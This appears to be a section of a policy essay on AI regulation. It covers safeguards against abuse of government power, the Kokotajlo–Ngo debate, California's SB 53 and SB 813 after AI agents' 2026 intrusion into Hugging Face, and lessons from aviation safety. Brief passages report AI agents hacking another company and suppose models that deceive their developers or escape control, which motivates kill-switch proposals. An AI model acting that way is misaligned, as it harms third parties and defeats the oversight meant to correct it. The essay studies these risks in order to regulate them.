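A legislature that wanted a blocking power could write protections against each form of abuse into the same law, though each protection has drawbacks.

| Abuse | Possible safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Selective approval | Scientists outside the deciding official's control give every comparable model the same tests | Companies may learn to train against the tests |
| Retaliation | The government gives notice and written reasons, and must prove its case at a quick hearing | A dangerous model may go free when the evidence is thin |
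| Surveillance | Inspectors can examine models and test records, but need a warrant to read users' conversations | They may miss some misuse |
| Control of speech | Officials may not consider the political views that a model expresses | Courts must separate opinion from dangerous manipulation |
| Exemption of state projects | Inspectors with security clearance review government systems and report to Congress | The public sees little of what they find |

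An expiry date would help with all five. Under the made-up 10% chance used earlier, a power that lapsed after one presidential term would carry a 10% risk of reaching an administration willing to abuse it, compared with 41% over five terms. Congress could renew the power, but it would first have to look at how officials had used it. But a hostile or distracted Congress might let a useful power lapse when it was needed.

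Written safeguards work only if courts enforce them and officials obey the courts. The 2018 law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic already had procedural protections, and the company says Hegseth ignored them, yet the majority upheld his decision. More precise wording would give judges less room to defer. A rule requiring the secretary to show that a particular model failed a particular test is harder to stretch than one about national-security risk. No wording would stop a president willing to defy the courts, but such a president could probably misuse the existing security laws too.

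Another disadvantage of leaving the subject to those laws and to informal arrangements is that outsiders may not know the rules. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House still had not made its own AI framework public in October 2026. If the standard is secret, a company that suspects officials of treating it worse than a rival cannot check both cases against it.

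## Whether flawed regulation is better than none

A fault in an AI law is a reason to have no law only if the world would be safer without that law. Critics can find a fault in every AI law and bill described so far, and many conclude that governments should leave AI alone. But these faults show only that the laws are worse than an ideal law, which no legislature can pass.

If a legislature rejects a flawed AI law, the result may be no law, a better law two years later, or a worse one passed in fear after a disaster. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, within seven weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001. People who fear that officials will abuse safety powers should therefore also consider what an emergency AI law might look like.

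### Kokotajlo's argument and Ngo's answer

In the comments on Tabarrok's essay, Kokotajlo complained that it didn't engage with the case for regulation. Kokotajlo wrote that supporters already knew governments often regulate badly, but believed that "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed". Spelled out, the argument has four steps.

1. AI regulation often misfires, and companies may capture it.
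2. Without regulation, companies will probably build artificial general intelligence in a way that ends in catastrophe.
3. Some regulation that a government could really pass would lower that risk, even after allowing for the ways it could misfire.
4. Governments should therefore try it.

Most of the argument depends on step 3. If the risk without regulation is high, a remedy is more urgent, but it doesn't follow that any particular law is a remedy.

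Another commenter argued that if governments neglect whatever happens after the next election, companies neglect whatever happens after the next quarter. Tabarrok replied that companies take the future into account better than governments do, because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn later. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm, while a politician about to leave office has no such asset to sell. This reply works for damage that a buyer would notice and pay less for, but it works badly for catastrophes, because a share price can't fall below zero and doesn't reflect harm to strangers that the company will never have to pay for.

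Ngo objected to the form of Kokotajlo's argument, saying that "X is terrible but we have to try it" could excuse almost anything if the speaker is pessimistic enough. He quoted the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant, who advises people who think everything is doomed to "try not to mess anything up". If they are right, they will probably fail no matter what they do. Their choices matter most if they are wrong, because a drastic measure could then ruin a future that would have turned out well.

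Kokotajlo answered that regulation often goes badly, but that this is different from being terrible. He added that Ngo's rule would also forbid surgery on a patient who will probably die without it.

A little arithmetic shows when each of them is right. Let q be the chance that the pessimists are right about AI. Suppose that a law lowers the risk of catastrophe by g points if they are right, and raises it by h points if they are wrong, for instance by helping someone set up a dictatorship. The law is worth having when

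q × g > (1 − q) × h.

| Benefit if the pessimists are right (g) | Harm if they are wrong (h) | Confidence in pessimism needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 2 points | 6% |
| 3 points | 2 points | 40% |
| 0.1 points | 2 points | 95% |
| 0.1 points | 0.01 points | 9% |

The first row is like Kokotajlo's surgery, where the operation gives a dying patient a real chance. Garrabrant's advice fits the third row, where things are so bad that the law hardly helps and the damage it could do elsewhere outweighs the benefit. The last row is like a disclosure law, which does little good but even less harm. "We have to try" is therefore a poor argument for a drastic law that probably won't work, though it is acceptable for a mild law that might.

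Garrabrant was also warning against "big unilateral" actions. A statute needs the votes of people who disagree about the danger, and they can repeal it, so the warning applies less to ordinary legislation than to a pivotal act. Kokotajlo asked Ngo which of the regulations that the pessimists were seriously proposing could cause a catastrophe through tyranny or incompetence. That is the right question, because h depends on the law, and a disclosure law has little in common with a worldwide ban with inspectors.

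Another commenter pointed out a further problem with Ngo's worry that governments would be worse at alignment than companies. Governments can work on AI whether or not they regulate companies. Stopping them from doing so would itself require a law.

### How weak laws help and hurt

Most AI safety laws that legislatures have passed are weak, so the practical question is usually whether a weak law is worth having. Even someone who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence has reasons to think it is. Disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reports can reveal dangers early, as defenders of "trust but verify" argue. Officials who handle the reports learn which companies can build frontier models and what a useful safety document looks like, and a later licensing system or ban would need people who know this. Legislators who have voted for a mild law may also be more willing to vote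 for a strict one.

On the other side, people may relax because a law exists, without noticing how little it does. Politicians may answer the next demand by saying they have already dealt with AI. Campaigners and legislators also have limited time, and a year spent on a weak bill is a big loss if dangerous systems are only a few years away. Drafting and negotiating a bill takes months, but an organisation can endorse one in an afternoon. SB 53 also wasn't competing with a stronger bill, since Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the year before.

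Two of these predictions contradict each other, because a mild law can't both increase and reduce support for a strict one. Psychologists have studied a similar effect in individuals, who may agree to a large request more readily after agreeing to a small one. Beaman and colleagues combined many of these experiments in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983) and found a small average effect, with many experiments showing no effect or the opposite one. Legislatures are also very different from people answering a stranger's request, so this is weak evidence either way.

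The American Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 dealt mainly with adulterated products and false labels, and did not require anyone to show that a medicine was safe. Officials who enforced it supported a much stricter bill in 1933, which stalled. In 1937 a company sold a liquid antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and it killed more than 100 people. The officials could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it didn't. Congress passed the stricter law the next year.

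In 1965, by contrast, Congress required a mild health warning on cigarette packets and stopped the states from requiring stronger ones. No federal agency got the power to regulate cigarettes themselves until 2009.

Two cases can't establish a rule, but one difference between them seems important. The 1906 act gave enforcement to officials who saw the law's gaps every day and wanted to close them, while the 1965 act prevented the states from going further. SB 53 is closer to the 1906 act, since it gives state offices a continuing job and doesn't limit later laws. A weak federal law that overrode the states would be closer to the 1965 act. But even the 1906 act took 32 years to lead to a stronger law, and few people who fear AI think they have that long.

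### California after the intrusion

California's SB 53 has provided a quicker test. The law had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The state decided that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in, and four responses followed.

| Response | What it does | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request, August 21 | Asks the state to cover models during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security rules | Changes no law |
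| SB 813, in force from January 1, 2027 | Lets the state designate private organisations to assess AI systems | Requires no developer to use one |
| Executive order, September 18 | Speeds up SB 813 and asks officials for recommendations | Puts no duty on developers |
| Recommendations, November 18 | Propose state standards, mandatory testing and shutdown powers | Need new legislation |

OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls the company the first major laboratory to ask for changes to the law. Its narrow proposal would require developers to monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not a model that deceived its own developer without acting against anyone else.

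SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Designated organisations must report to the agency and the legislature every year. The bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the scheme as voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

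Earlier versions of SB 813 would have done more, though not all of it for safety. One would have created a state commission on AI standards. Another would have protected certified developers from lawsuits, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described as civil immunity. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and legislators then dropped that too. This removed the main incentive to volunteer for an assessment, along with the risk that a weak certificate would shield a careless company.

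The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moves the deadline for publishing the verification organisations' application criteria forward by eight months, to May 1, 2027, and sets a deadline for the state's registry of AI auditors. It also asks officials to advise on four possible changes to the law. These measures are more modest than the new safety rules that some headlines said Newsom had ordered.

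- Large frontier developers would have independent verifiers on site.
- Outsiders would verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies now write for themselves.
- Frontier models would need a "kill switch", which outsiders would keep testing.
- Companies would have to report a range of loss-of-control incidents, including the kind that occurred in 2026.

The recommendations that resulted from Newsom's order go further than the order itself. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Both changes would fill gaps that critics had already identified, and Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the kill switch was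 part of the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

None of this was law by early December. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that Newsom planned another order to help agencies prepare for bills that four legislators had drafted. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" into law.

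The incident explains more of the timing than SB 53 does, although the sequence looks like a weak law leading to a stronger one. Newsom's order cites AI agents' hacking of other companies as background, and Kuang describes it as a response to growing public alarm. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion voluntarily, not because SB 53 required it. The law's procedure for proposing updates, through the Department of Technology, doesn't begin until January 2027.

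SB 813 fits neither explanation well. FastDemocracy's *SB 813* shows that a senator introduced the bill in February 2025, before SB 53 passed, and that the Senate approved it 31 to 7 in January 2026, before the intrusion. Connecticut and Virginia had already adopted similar frameworks, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), though California's officials call theirs the first in the nation. The idea therefore predates the intrusion, which may still have helped the bill through its last stages.

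SB 53 did influence what people asked for. OpenAI proposed an amendment to it, and two of the four changes in Newsom's order would revise the law's reporting definition and verify its documents. At the August hearing, legislators could ask why a definition had failed to cover a particular event, which is easier to act on than a general fear of AI. Similarly, the drug law of 1938 got the votes to pass because of a disaster, and officials with experience of a weak earlier law had helped to prepare it.

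Comparisons with other legislatures provide some evidence for each side. Illinois passed its audit requirement before the intrusion, so a state can go beyond SB 53 without a scandal. New York weakened its bill to match California's. Congress had no frontier law when the news broke, and its talks about a blocking power stalled within weeks. But Congress is more divided than California's legislature, so its failure doesn't show that a weak federal law would have helped.

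There is less sign that SB 53 made Californians complacent. In January 2026, the month it took effect, the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) analysed a proposed ballot measure to create a commission with power to regulate frontier AI companies. If legislators now fail to pass the new bills, that would be better evidence that a weak law and a few executive orders can displace a strong law.

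### Aviation safety

Supporters of regulation often point to flying, which became extremely safe under regulators who made serious mistakes. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated the worldwide risk to airline passengers in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024).

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
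| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of 39. Better engines, radar, simulators and weather forecasts would have saved many lives without regulators, so the table alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rules. In 2018–2022, the risk was about 36 times as high in the countries with the worst records as in those with the best. The countries with the worst records tend to have weaker regulators, but many are also poorer, with worse airports and older aircraft.

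Individual accidents are better evidence, because they show how investigation and regulation prevented a repeat. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction to approach the airport. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines. The government soon required large airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. In 1976 it also set up a confidential system, run by NASA, through which pilots can report near misses with some protection from punishment.

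Airline regulation also shows that an industry can capture one kind of regulation without making another kind useless. The Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's example of capture, regulated competition, while another agency regulated safety. In 1978 Congress voted to phase out most of the limits on competition but kept the safety rules, and flying went on getting safer.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how safety regulation can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying 96% of its own work, an official told the *New York Times*. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents who did this delegated work said they had seen possible undue pressure. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor, and had made it more powerful during development without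 telling all the relevant officials. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software.

The agency also reacted slowly. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. The second crash killed 157 people. Even with both crashes included, 2018–2022 was the safest period in the table, so a system with a badly compromised part can still do well overall.

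Some of the conditions behind aviation's safety record are missing in AI. Everyone agrees that a crash is a failure, but experts disagree about what a dangerous AI system would look like. Thousands of aircraft of the same type fly for decades, so a lesson from one accident protects many later flights, whereas an AI developer may replace its model within months. Passengers who fear a crash stop buying tickets, which is partly why the American aviation industry asked for federal safety rules in the 1920s. Chatbot users have less reason to stay away, because using a chatbot adds almost nothing to their own risk from a later model escaping control. Such an escape could also prevent people from investigating later failures, which no air crash could have done.

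Legislators can copy other parts of the system. They could create an investigator separate from the regulator, with a legal right of access to logs and staff, as the United States has for air accidents. They could protect companies and engineers who report near misses. They could also learn from Boeing that people who certify a product shouldn't depend on its maker for their jobs or their information. SB 813 requires verifiers to be independent of the companies they assess, which addresses the concern about jobs. A voluntary scheme does little to secure the information verifiers need, because a company that dislikes their questions can stop answering.

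### Whether the objections are consistent

Some pairs of objections to regulation can't both be true of the same law at the same time, but critics often list all the objections together as though each added to the case.

| Pair of objections | When both can hold |
|---|---|
| The law changes nothing, and it stops useful progress | Only if it affects different companies differently |
| A weak law ends demand for more, and it is the first step to tyranny | Only at different times or in different places |
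| Nobody can align advanced AI, and a dictator will use it to rule forever | Only if weaker systems, which people can control, are enough for the dictator |

A law that companies can obey by publishing what they already do won't drive researchers abroad, bankrupt startups or give a president control of the industry. Some supporters and opponents rely on the same prediction, that weak rules will lead to strong ones, which the supporters want and the opponents fear. The evidence for this prediction is thin whichever side makes it.

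Opponents of regulation avoid these contradictions if they argue that a law can be weak against powerful companies and harsh on everyone else.

1. Large companies can influence a rule, hire people to comply with it, and fight a penalty in court for years. Small ones can't.
2. Regulators with few staff will therefore win most of their cases against small companies.
3. Most of the danger comes from the large companies, because they build the most capable systems.
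4. The law will therefore impose heavy costs where there is little danger and do little where there is a lot.

This is the general form of Kokotajlo's "selective pause". Suppose that the largest developers account for 90% of the danger and only 5% of them comply, while 90% of the others do. Weighted by danger, compliance is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 13.5%. The worked example at the start assumed 60% compliance, which removed 1.8 points of risk. At 13.5%, the rule would remove only 0.4 points. If it also added a point of risk by concentrating power in the largest companies, it would do more harm than good, even with 90% of the smaller developers complying.

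Europe's data-protection law, which took effect in May 2018, showed some of this pattern in its early years. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites soon cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European visitors. Concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Ireland's regulator, which supervises many of the American technology giants in Europe, did not fine one until December 2020, when it fined Twitter €450,000. The pattern later weakened. Most of the rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, and in 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner €1.2 billion.

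SB 53 doesn't fit the pattern, because it is mild towards all companies and exempts small ones from most of its duties. The November recommendations could fit better, since they call for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". If legislators took that literally and let the largest developers shape the standards, California could replace a weak law with one that is harsh only on some companies.

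A company's standing with the government matters as well as its size. Anthropic was one of the richest AI companies when the Pentagon designated it a security risk. A government that goes easy on its friends and punishes its critics would make the same law toothless for one large company and oppressive for another, and a revenue threshold wouldn't prevent that. Regulators could make unfair treatment based on size or political favor easier to spot by publishing every inspection, exemption and penalty, along with the company's size and the reason for the decision.
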